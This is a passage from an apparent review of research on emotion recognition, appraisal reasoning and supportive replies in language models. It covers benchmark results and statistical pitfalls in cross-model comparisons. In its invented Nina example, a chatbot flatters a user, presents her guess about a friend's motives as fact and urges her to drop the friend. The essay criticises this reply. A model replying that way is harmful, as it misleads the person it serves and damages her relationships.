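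Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, in *Two systems for empathy*, looked for a dissociation in patients with brain damage. Eleven had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, above the eyes, and eight to the inferior frontal gyrus, further to the side. They were compared with 11 patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about stories that tested what one character knows of another's beliefs, chose the right emotion for 52 photographs of eyes, and filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. The ventromedial group did worst on the stories and reported less perspective-taking. The inferior frontal group did worst on the photographs and scored lower on affective empathy. Each of these two groups did worse than the other on one of the combined scores, and the result held after the researchers controlled for age, education,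 verbal ability and the size of the damage.

It is less clear which abilities crossed over. The questionnaire relies on self-report, which may be especially unreliable after a frontal lobe injury. Its scales also correlated weakly with the tasks the researchers grouped them with. Reported perspective-taking correlated with the story scores at 0.20, and reported concern for others correlated with recognising emotions at 0.02. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems may partly overlap.

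Later research also makes one side of the contrast less clear. In their 2008 data, the ventromedial patients recognised emotions normally. But Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite several studies in which such patients had trouble recognising emotions, especially fear and disgust. *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, another review, concludes that the two kinds of perspective-taking are only partly dissociable. It also cautions that tasks may differ in how much planning and attention they require, which is the same problem of unequal difficulty.

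Scheffer and colleagues raised another possibility, that these patients can empathise but are unwilling to. They repeatedly asked 13 ventromedial patients to choose between describing a refugee child in a photograph and concentrating on what the child felt. The patients chose the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the patients avoided empathy. In a language model, the counterpart of willingness is default behaviour, which a different instruction may change.

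### Comparing models with each other

A weak correlation between two tests across many models suggests that the abilities they measure don't vary together. How weak it has to be depends on how strongly language models' scores usually correlate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Each benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76. If the factor is the only thing the benchmarks have in common, any two of them should correlate at about 0.58 or more (0.76 × 0.76). Two emotional tests that correlated at 0.2 across a similar range of models would therefore be unusual, while a correlation of 0.6 might reflect nothing specifically emotional. It might not even reflect a general ability, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language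 model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the general factor may mainly track model size.

### Testing one model on the same scenarios

Comparisons across models provide little evidence about any one model, so researchers studying a single model can test both abilities on the same scenarios. They show the model a message and ask which emotion the writer has. They ask for a reply to the same message in a separate conversation, because naming the emotion first might change the reply. Each scenario then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model identified the emotion correctly and whether it replied well. Here are invented results for two models on 200 scenarios.

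| | Model F: good reply | Model F: bad reply | Model G: good reply | Model G: bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognised | 90 | 60 | 79 | 71 |
| Emotion not recognised | 15 | 35 | 26 | 24 |

Models F and G both recognise the emotion in 150 scenarios (75%) and reply well in 105 (52.5%), so separate tests of the two abilities would give them identical scores. But F replies well more often when it has recognised the emotion (60%) than when it has not (30%), while G replies well about equally often in either case (about 53% and 52%).

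The 95% confidence interval for F's difference of 30 percentage points runs from about 15 to 45 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A study of one model can be this precise because it has 200 scenarios, whereas a comparison across models has only as many cases as there are models.

The 60 scenarios in which F recognises the emotion but replies badly resemble GPT-5's answer to the anniversary message. They are weaker evidence than they look, because their number depends on what score the testers count as a good reply. The scoring guide in *EmoOmni* (2026) gives two points to a reply that fits the type and strength of the person's emotion, one to a reply that is polite but formulaic, and none to a reply that clashes with the emotion. Fewer scenarios would count as bad replies if one point were enough than if two were required. Lucky guesses on the recognition questions also inflate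 the number. With four options per question, a model that knows the answer in 133 scenarios and guesses in the other 67 will get about 150 right.

A link like F's may also have an outside cause. A confusing message, for example, makes both the question and the reply harder, even if the model handles them separately. Researchers can rule this out by changing only what the model takes the emotion to be. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Structured Reasoning and Reflective Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which one component predicts the emotion and passes it on. When the prediction changed from "angry" to "frustrated", the opening of the reply changed from "You're just" to the gentler "Maybe". This illustrates the test but doesn't show how ordinary chatbots behave, because it is a single dialogue from a system designed to pass the label along.

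### How noise and narrow samples create dissociations

Comparisons across models can make closely related abilities look separate. One reason is that random error in the tests lowers the observed correlation. Suppose the true correlation between answering questions and replying is 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 for the questions and 0.56 for the replies. Applying the correction for unreliability in reverse gives an observed correlation of about 0.60 × √(0.70 × 0.56), or 0.38.

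Error does even more harm to the gap between a model's two scores. If both are z-scores, the reliability of the gap is:

(average of the two reliabilities − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation)

With the same numbers, this is (0.63 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.4, so about 60% of the variation in the gaps would be noise.

Large gaps would also be common. Bates and colleagues stress that judging how unusual a gap is requires knowing how closely the two measures correlate. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, fewer than one case in 100,000 has a gap of at least two standard deviations in either direction. If they correlate at 0.38, about 7% of cases do, so nine unrelated models have a roughly even chance of including at least one. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make a similar point with a neural network that has a single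 mechanism. Its apparent double dissociations were the expected extremes of a bell curve. A researcher who searches a results table for the two most contrasting models will usually find an impressive pair.

Range restriction weakens correlations further. If the models in a study are more alike on one ability than models in general, and *u* is their spread on it as a fraction of the usual spread, then:

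restricted correlation = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

If the true correlation *r* is 0.60 and the spread is half the usual, the observed correlation falls to 0.35 even with perfect tests. Imperfect tests lower it further, because the same amount of error is larger relative to the smaller real differences. In the example, halving the true spread in the ability that the questions measure would lower the observed correlation from 0.38 to about 0.15.

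Then there is the number of models. To find the 95% confidence interval for a correlation, statisticians transform it, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of cases *n*, and reverse the transformation:

transformed *r* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

A correlation of 0.38 across nine models has a 95% confidence interval of −0.38 to 0.83, so the abilities could be closely related, unrelated or somewhat opposed. Even an observed correlation of 0.60 would have an interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.90). A study would need about 28 models for the interval around a correlation of 0.38 to exclude zero.

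This formula assumes that the models are independent cases, which they rarely are, because developers release models in families that share data, design and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Across 349 models, those with the same developer or architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models.

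Choosing one model from each developer helps, but it may not be enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This makes it unwise to assume that the models have nothing in common, although errors on individual questions do not show directly how far the models would share a gap between two abilities.

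A rough formula shows how much families can matter for a correlation between two tests:

effective number of models = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*)

Here *m* is the number of models in each family, and *a* and *b* are the correlations between models in the same family on the two tests. Nine models from three families, with *a* and *b* both at 0.8, carry about as much information as four independent models. With four models, the confidence interval covers almost the whole range from −1 to 1.

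Researchers can instead account for model families in the analysis. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each family a shared ability term, alongside the effects of size and training data. When developers do not disclose a model's ancestry, a method called PhyloLM infers it from the model's outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 30 models.

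### What a convincing demonstration requires

A study that claims a dissociation between emotional abilities in language models should meet these conditions:

- Two models cross over, with each difference larger than its margin of error, and the researchers chose the pair in advance or confirmed the pattern on new scenarios.
- Neither test is so easy or so hard that most models get nearly the same score.
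- The researchers report the reliability of both tests and correct the correlation for it.
- The correlation between the emotional tests is clearly lower than the correlation between other benchmarks of similar reliability across the same models.
- The confidence interval excludes a strong positive correlation, after allowing for models from the same family.
- The gap remains when the researchers ask for a different style of reply and when they use a different judge.
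- For a claim about a single model, both abilities are tested on the same scenarios, and replies are hardly better where the model recognised the emotion. The interval around the difference must be narrow enough to exclude a substantial link.
- For a claim about separate mechanisms, there is evidence from inside the network, such as a change to one part that harms one ability and spares the other.

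## Recognising emotions and reasoning about them

To find out whether recognising emotions and reasoning about them are separate abilities in language models, researchers need tests that measure one without the other. Such tests are hard to write because working out what someone feels often requires reasoning about their situation.

### Where perception ends

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, distinguish recognising an emotion from reasoning about it by the evidence each uses. Recognition relies on surface features of a text, mainly emotion words, while reasoning relies on context. "I'm furious with Tom" requires only recognition, but a reader told only that a student studied all summer and failed the exam has to reason about how the student feels. On this definition, concealed emotions fall under reasoning, whereas Lv and colleagues count them as perception.

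A rough way to tell whether a test item measures perception or cognition is to remove the background and see whether people can still name the emotion. Suppose someone drops a tray of glasses and a colleague says "Great job." In writing, the remark reads as praise unless the reader knows about the glasses, so detecting the sarcasm takes inference and tests cognition. In a recording, a sneering tone might be enough to reveal the sarcasm, in which case the remark would test perception.

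Polite resentment is a similar case. In an item from Lv and colleagues, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what to change, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The question is polite on its own, and only the earlier criticism reveals the resentment. The answer key gives aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance", mistaking resistance for hurt. All the models also did worse on concealed emotions than on apparent ones, as expected if the concealed items require reasoning too.

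Mixed feelings can look just like concealment. A father who smiles through tears at his daughter's wedding may be hiding sadness, or he may be both happy and sad. In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a proposal for a new dataset, Wang and Zhou (2026) point out that conflicting cues can also come from personal style or context. Concealment doesn't always produce conflicting cues either. For example, a frightened person may watch a horror film with a blank face. Wang and Zhou want labels for concealed emotions to be based on what the person reports or on the design of the experiment.

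Spotting a concealed emotion is mostly inference, at least in writing. A perception test with many items about concealed emotions will correlate with a cognition test partly because both require the same reasoning. A low score on the perception test does not show that a model is bad at perceiving emotions.

### Emotions in people's own words

Even when nobody is hiding their feelings, the correct label depends on who assigns it. Most datasets use labels from annotators, who guess what a writer felt. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the writers' own words instead. For their dataset, EXPRESS, they collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their feelings. They then blanked out the emotion words (251 different ones) and had 14 models fill them in. In one post, someone who has won a film role worries that the director will discover they have no acting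 experience. The missing word is "afraid".

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the chatbots, chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time. Because "angry" and "furious" mean nearly the same thing, Shu and colleagues also broke each word into eight basic emotions plus positive and negative sentiment, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the writer's word on all ten. This raised GPT-4o's score only to 39%. Giving the model four solved examples from similar posts raised the score to 44%.

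These figures probably understate what the model can recognise. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019 that learned by filling in blanks, matched the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o (32%). RoBERTa is unlikely to understand emotions better than GPT-4o, so the task must partly measure skill at guessing which word a person would type.

Shu and colleagues also asked three emotion experts to compare the model's word with the writer's, without knowing which was whose, on 213 posts where GPT-4o had got the basic emotions wrong. The majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and thought both fitted equally well for 5. There was no majority for the other 22. The writers presumably knew what they felt, so the model's word could be plausible but still wrong. But if experts can't pick out the writer's word, the post may not contain enough information to identify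 the exact emotion.

Some errors were more systematic. The models tended to understate the intensity of a feeling, choosing "angry" instead of "furious" or "afraid" instead of "terrified". They also used "anxious" and "overwhelmed" for a wide range of states that people described with more varied words.

### Adding voice and face

Recordings should make perception easier to isolate, because a frown or a tone of voice carries information that is not in the words. Hu and colleagues have added newer models to EmoBench-M, which now compares 27 models on 13 tasks with video, sound and text. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro has the highest average, at 70.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 66.5%, compared with 25.4% for random guessing.

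In one task, which is close to pure perception, a model names the emotion in a clip of speech. In another, which is close to pure inference, it decides whether a remark is sarcastic.

| Model | Input besides text | Emotion in speech | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (7 billion parameters) | sound | 71.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | video without sound | 59.4% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | video with sound | 72.1% | 85.6% |
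| Random guessing | | 12.5% | 50% |

Qwen2-Audio and GPT-5.2 each outscore the other on one task, probably because they received different inputs and not because the tasks require separate abilities. This pattern would normally be evidence of a double dissociation, but GPT-5.2 had to judge voices without hearing them, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which received both picture and sound, does at least as well as either model on both tasks. The sarcasm scores also show that a hard case can quickly become easier. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, scored only 58.6%, not far above chance.

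Across all 27 models, the published averages for basic recognition and for socially complex emotion (humour, sarcasm and explaining why people laugh) correlate at about 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.80. The true interval is wider because many of the models belong to the same families. The correlation is close to the 0.52 to 0.57 found between perceiving emotions and the other branches in people who took the MSCEIT 2. It is also close to the roughly 0.58 expected between any two general benchmarks, so it may have little to do with emotion. Still, these data give no reason to think that perception and inference are separate abilities in these models.

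The results are less informative about ambiguous cases. Three reviewers labelled every clip, and Hu and colleagues kept only the clips where the majority agreed with the original label. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it probably removes many clips of people with mixed feelings.

In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to score recognition and reasoning on the same 6,500 video clips. The best of the 20 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised only 39.3% of the emotions. For the reasoning score, one language model split each answer into steps and another, GPT-4o, judged whether each step was correct.

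| Model | Recognition | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 79.8% |
| HumanOmni | 36.0% | 0.3% |

HumanOmni's reasoning score doesn't measure its reasoning, because it usually answers with a single word and leaves no steps to mark. The crossover between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o looks more informative, since both write about four steps per answer. But GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own. Five human experts agreed closely with its marks on a sample of 373 steps, which suggests that its marking is generally reliable but doesn't rule out some bias towards its own answers. A step such as "the man is frowning" could also earn credit for reasoning, although it only describes what is visible.

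Across all 20 models, the two scores correlate at about 0.09. Leaving out three models that rarely write any reasoning raises this to about 0.28, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.67, so the study can't show whether the abilities are related. Later researchers also can't simply add models to it. *MER-R1* (2026) had to use a Gemini model as the judge because GPT-4o was no longer available.

Missing sound may explain some of the low recognition scores, since Zhang and colleagues gave the GPT and Gemini models only pictures and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fear in one clip where it was clear from the audio. But *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), a test of emotion in speech, reports that even with audio, leading models struggle with states such as contemplation and interest, which may not sound very distinctive.

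If perception and inference differ, thinking step by step should help inference more than perception. Results on EmoBench-M weakly support this. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL, which reasons at length before answering, scores 11 points lower than the ordinary version on basic recognition but the same on socially complex emotion. However, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash is slightly worse than the ordinary version at both. On EXPRESS, asking models to think step by step lowered most scores and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged, although some smaller models did worse partly because they stopped answering in the required format.

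### Standard tests of emotional intelligence

The best-known evidence that language models reason well about emotions comes from Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five tests designed for people to six models: two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1), DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot 365. Each model took each test ten times. They compared the results with human scores from the studies that first validated the tests.

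| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | choose the most effective action in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | choose the emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | choose the pair of emotions a character feels | 85% | 67% |
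| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | choose two helpful thoughts about one's own emotion | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | choose how to deal with another person's emotion | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The human samples were mostly students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests to 467 adults in Britain and the United States, using short versions of two of them. These adults averaged 62%, still well below the models.

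All six models averaged between 76% and 84%. These scores are so close that the tests are a poor way to find out whether models that reason better about emotions also perceive them better or write better replies.

Some of the same questions were hard for both people and models. Across the 105 questions that Schlegel and colleagues compared, the share of correct answers from people correlated at 0.46 with the share from models. The models agreed with one another much more closely.

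### Appraisal theory

A model might do well on such tests by associating situations with emotions, such as funerals with sadness. Appraisal theory offers a way to check whether it does more. According to this theory, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event: whether it helps or harms their goals, who is responsible, whether it is fair, and how much control they have. Someone who loses a job and blames an unjust manager is therefore likely to be angry, while someone who loses it and blames their own carelessness is more likely to feel regret.

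Reasoning forward means inferring an emotion from an event and its appraisal, while reasoning backward means inferring what happened from the emotion. Some backward questions are easy to answer by association. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel's team give the example of Alex, who suddenly feels afraid while walking home. The options include forgetting his office keys and hearing footsteps in a dark alley. Fear and dark alleys often appear together in stories, so a model could choose correctly without considering how Alex sees his situation.

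Yeo and Jaidka wrote items where association is less useful. In one, John and Bill are contestants on a game show with a prize of $10,000. Each secretly chooses to split or steal, after promising the other to split. The possible results are:

| John | Bill | John wins |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | $5,000 |
| Split | Steal | nothing |
| Steal | Split | $10,000 |
| Steal | Steal | nothing |

The model learns only that John felt very angry when the choices came out, and has to say what both men chose. The reasoning goes as follows:

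1. Anger usually means that something has gone against a person's goals. John wanted money, so the two results in which he wins some are unlikely.
2. Anger also usually involves blaming someone else. Bill broke his promise in both of the remaining results, so this does not yet decide between them.
3. If John had stolen too, he would have broken his own promise and could hardly call the result unfair. The most likely answer is that John split and Bill stole.

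If the item uses "disappointed" instead, the third step no longer applies, because people can be disappointed without feeling wronged. John may then have either split or stolen. Further questions cover whom John holds responsible, whether he thinks the result is fair and whether it met his goals.

Yeo and Jaidka gave 150 backward items to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models tended to answer that John split and Bill stole, whether John was angry, disappointed or regretful. Yeo and Jaidka see this as a failure to distinguish similar emotions, but their own table of theoretical predictions allows that outcome for all three emotions, so the answer is not an error.

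The follow-up questions are better evidence of weakness. Llama's ratings of who was responsible did not differ reliably from one emotion to another. The other three models' ratings did, but they did not consistently match the theory's predictions.

In the forward task, the models read what both men chose and sometimes also what John thought of the result, then picked one of six emotions. They agreed with the theory on 52% to 58% of 432 items, where guessing would give about 17%. Some, including Gemma, gave high ratings for anger whenever John thought the result unfair, regardless of what had happened. That fits a simple association between unfairness and anger, though people might make the same association. It is hard to say how poor these results are without human scores. Three of the four models were also very small, even for 2025.

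### Emotions that are too tidy

*Too Categorical to be Human (2025)*, since updated with models from 2026, tests appraisal on a larger scale. Its benchmark, CoRE, has 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. For each scenario, the respondent imagines being in the situation and feeling a named emotion, then rates the experience on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was. Eight language models and 72 Americans gave ratings.

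The models' ratings broadly resembled people's but distinguished much more sharply between emotions. For example, the models rated different cases of guilt as more alike than people did, and rated guilt as more different from other emotions. The researchers also trained a simple program to identify the emotion from the ratings alone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'.

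Newer models were no more humanlike in this respect. GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the least variation within an emotion and the strongest separation between emotions. Part of the human variation comes from raters disagreeing substantially about the same scenario, but the researchers report that the result holds when they control for noise in the human data.

When the researchers left out the name of the emotion, the models identified a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time. Human checkers had confirmed that each scenario suited its intended emotion, but agreeing with a suggested emotion is easier than thinking of it unprompted. An LLM judge also sorted the models' free answers into the 15 categories, and may have made mistakes.

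The researchers also examined one model family, Olmo 3, at several stages of training. Variation within each emotion was low from the start. The separation between emotions grew most in the middle stage, and post-training changed neither much. If other models develop the same way, their concepts of emotions form before post-training, which determines much of how they reply to people.

### Stories from real people

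Textbook cases favour a tidy view of emotions, so events that people have lived through make a fairer test. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses accounts from 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who described a recent event, explained how they had seen it, rated it on 22 appraisals and chose words for what they had felt. For 500 of the stories, five strangers each read only the story and guessed the writer's other answers. Language models did the same task, so they can be compared directly with human observers.

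| | Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | Negative emotions, F1 | Positive emotions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 |

Both models predicted the appraisals and the negative emotions better than the strangers did, but were worse at positive emotions. They often missed hope and gratitude, which matters because at least 227 of the 1,000 stories involved both positive and negative emotions. The weakness on positive emotions depends on how the scores are averaged. The table gives the average score per story, but when Sun and colleagues pooled all the positive labels instead, Claude scored slightly above the strangers (0.535 against 0.525).

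Sun and colleagues also conclude that models fall short of people in explaining how someone saw an event, but the evidence for this is mixed. Human judges chose the observers' and Claude's explanations as the best almost equally often (15.2% and 14.9% of the time). The judges also found Claude's explanations consistent with the storyteller's own 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the observers'.

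Every model predicted the appraisals better when given the storyteller's own explanation. When the models used explanations they had generated themselves, most of their predictions got worse. GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055. Sun and colleagues noticed exaggerated emotional language in these explanations, which may have misled the models. Whatever the cause, a model can name a person's emotions well without being able to produce reasoning that leads to them.

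Sun and colleagues also replaced the storyteller's explanation with that of a stranger who had interpreted the event differently, and checked whether the models' predictions moved in the right direction. The predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen 3.5 mostly did. Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, responded more weakly, although their scores for negative emotions (0.601 and 0.593) were only slightly lower than the other models'. Asking the models only for the emotion would have made them look more alike than they are.

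The models had most trouble with appraisals of responsibility, control and certainty. Responsibility was also a weak point in Yeo and Jaidka's game-show items, and agreement between such different tests makes the weakness more likely to be real. It would matter in conversation, because what comforts someone depends on whether they blame themselves, another person or nobody.

### Why high scores and weak reasoning can coexist

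The standard tests depend partly on appraisal theory. The STEU's answer key is based on the theory, so models that score 78% on the test must know a good deal about how appraisals relate to emotions. But the test mostly measures whether models can infer an emotion from its cause. Only 6 of the 42 questions go from an emotion to its cause, so a model could get all six wrong and still score 86%.

The tidy emotion concepts that models show on CoRE may even help them on such tests. The tests use short stories about typical cases, and most of the answers come from theory, so a system with sharply defined concepts of anger and guilt should do well. People draw on their own more varied experience, which can lead them away from the official answer. Sharply defined concepts would be less useful for understanding someone whose guilt doesn't follow the usual pattern. Schlegel's team acknowledge that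 well-structured stories don't show how models cope with real conversations, where emotions are often ambiguous.

The answer format also affects scores. The Blends test offers five pairs of emotions, and the models chose correctly 85% of the time. Mixed feelings were harder in CAREBench, where the models had to decide how many emotions a person felt as well as which ones. But multiple choice cannot be the whole explanation, because a model has also done well on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, where test-takers describe in their own words what characters would feel. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4 scored 97, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women.

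The models may also have seen the tests during training, but a comparison of public and protected tests counts against memorisation as the main cause of their high scores. The questions of the STEM, the STEU and the Blends test are public, while those of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test are protected by copyright. If memorisation were the main cause, the models' lead over humans should be larger on the public tests, but it is 18 to 26 percentage points on those and 30 on both parts of the protected test. The comparison is imperfect because the human samples differ and protected questions can still leak.

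Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Readers rated 88% of the new scenarios as not very similar to any original, so the model was not just repeating the originals. On average, people found the new versions about as difficult as the old ones, but some tests became much easier or harder. People scored 93% on the new STEM, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on the new Blends test, compared with 68%. Internal consistency, a measure of reliability based on how closely a test's questions relate to one another, was only 0.11 for the new STEU, compared with 0.41 for the original. ChatGPT-4 evidently knew enough about emotions to write plausible questions, but not to write consistently good ones.

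## Responding well to a person in an emotional conversation

Written replies have no answer key, and researchers who study interaction can mean at least four different things when they call a reply good:

- Warmth: the reply sounds caring.
- Preference: the person who receives the reply likes it, or would choose it over another.
- Fit: the reply suits this particular person, given their history and what they want from the conversation.
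- Benefit: the person is better off afterwards, for example because they feel calmer or make a better decision.

In an invented case, Nina's friend Clare cancels dinner twice in a month because her father is in hospital. Nina doesn't know this, and tells a chatbot that Clare obviously doesn't want her around any more. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry, and that Nina has been a loyal friend who deserves better. It adds that Clare clearly doesn't value her, so Nina should stop making the effort. Nina feels understood, gives the reply the top rating and stops answering Clare's messages.

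The reply is warm and Nina likes it, but it harms her. The chatbot could not know why Clare cancelled, yet it presented Nina's guess as a fact. It could have been just as warm about Nina's hurt without claiming to know Clare's reasons.

Most of the evidence is about how warm people find a reply and whether they prefer it, because researchers can measure both by asking them.

### Models against people

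The benchmark *HEART* (2026), from the company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, compares people and models on the same 300 conversations. Most come from a public collection in which one crowdworker describes a stressful situation and another, with brief training, offers support. Each conversation stops at the supporter's turn to reply. Sixteen models and 12 people, some of them clinicians, wrote the next message in one to three sentences. Three of the people answered each conversation. Human raters compared the messages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

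When raters compared a model's message with a person's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest a tie. Excluding ties, the models won about 57% of the time. This modest lead is an average across strong and weak models, as the Elo-type ratings show.

| Writer | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,612 |
| Polaris 4.0 (Hippocratic AI) | 1,604 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,541 |
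| Best of the three human messages | 1,510 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,385 |
| Supporters in the original conversations | 1,343 |

By the Elo formula, GPT-5 should beat the best human message about 64% of the time, and the best human message should beat the original supporter's about 72% of the time. The gap between the best human messages and the original supporters' is therefore larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the best human messages. Half of the 16 models rated below the best human messages. Polaris's second place calls for some caution, because the company that sells it helped run the study.

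LLM judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of the comparisons, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). When the human raters were divided, LLM judges' agreement with them fell to 61.3%. When LLM judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic messages.

Supportive writing may also depend on general ability. Across 15 of the models, the HEART rating correlates at 0.70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. However, without three Llama models that score low on both, the correlation falls to about 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.80. It is therefore unclear how much general ability matters for support among the stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's o3 have the same score on the index, but o3 rates more than 115 points higher on HEART.

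Models have a larger lead in a study of support after verbal harassment. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked four models, 604 laypeople and 216 mental health professionals to advise someone who had received an abusive message online. The messages ranged from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die." Another 431 people then imagined being the target and rated three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a professional and a layperson.

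| Average rating (1 to 7) | GPT-4o | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Confidence in coping | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |

Overall, 68% of participants preferred the model's reply, and 81% did so for the severe messages. Reply length did not explain the difference, and the results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

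The professionals scored lower than the laypeople on emotional validation, which suggests the task suited them badly. They wrote a short text to an imaginary patient they knew almost nothing about, whereas in their normal work they can ask questions and see how the patient reacts. The raters also saw only 18 of GPT-4o's replies, which the researchers had picked as typical.

The study does not show whether the advice would have worked, because no participant had to act on it. The models suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply on average, compared with 1.3 for people. The measure of confidence in coping partly reflects whether a reply helps the reader make a plan, so a list of suggestions has an advantage. About 65% of the models' suggestions were active, such as reporting or confronting the harasser, while 75% of the laypeople's involved avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking them. Confronting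 a stranger who makes threats could easily make things worse.

### Replies built from a template

The preference for AI replies is well established. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. People rate the same text as less empathic when told an AI wrote it, so the advantage must come from the text itself.

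To find out what is in those words, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from three models and from 27 people with a background in psychology. As expected, readers rated the models' replies as more empathic. The researchers then labelled each phrase with one of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice or sharing a similar experience. Most of the AI replies followed the same order:

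1. Express sympathy (optional).
2. Restate what the person said and tell them that their feelings make sense.
3. Add more sympathy or some encouragement (optional).
4. Give advice and information, and relate it to the person's situation.
5. Return to validation, encouragement or a more hopeful view of the problem, then give more advice.

This template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies but only 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with 1,000 posts and newer models, it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies but only 6.4% of the human ones, which this time were popular Reddit comments.

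One person wrote that losing at a video game made them so angry that they harmed themselves. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it was sorry, called their passion for the game understandable, and listed six strategies, with professional help last, after time limits and jumping jacks. The reply sounds kind and each suggestion is reasonable, but most of it would have suited someone who gets angry at games without harming themselves.

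Some steps in the template are optional and others can repeat, so two quite different replies can both match it. The human figures also depend on who is writing. People with a background in psychology may match the template more often than Reddit users because they have learned that validating feelings before giving advice works well. Gueorguieva and colleagues also can't rule out that a few of them used AI. About 68% of the Reddit comments shared a personal experience, which a model could only do by making one up, so some of the difference isn't a failing in the models.

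Still, a model that follows the same plan for almost everyone is adapting to them less than its warmth suggests. *HEART* found a similar pattern, with people spreading their messages more evenly over 15 support strategies while models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In 20 of the conversations, the researchers had used a language model to make the person seeking help angry or hostile. In these, people named the tension or set a boundary more often than models did, and the leading models, which had done better than people in ordinary conversations, only matched them. Twenty conversations are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

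Unlike those two studies, *AttuneBench* (2026) asked the people in distress what they wanted. It treats predicting the reply a particular user wants as a separate skill.

### What readers miss

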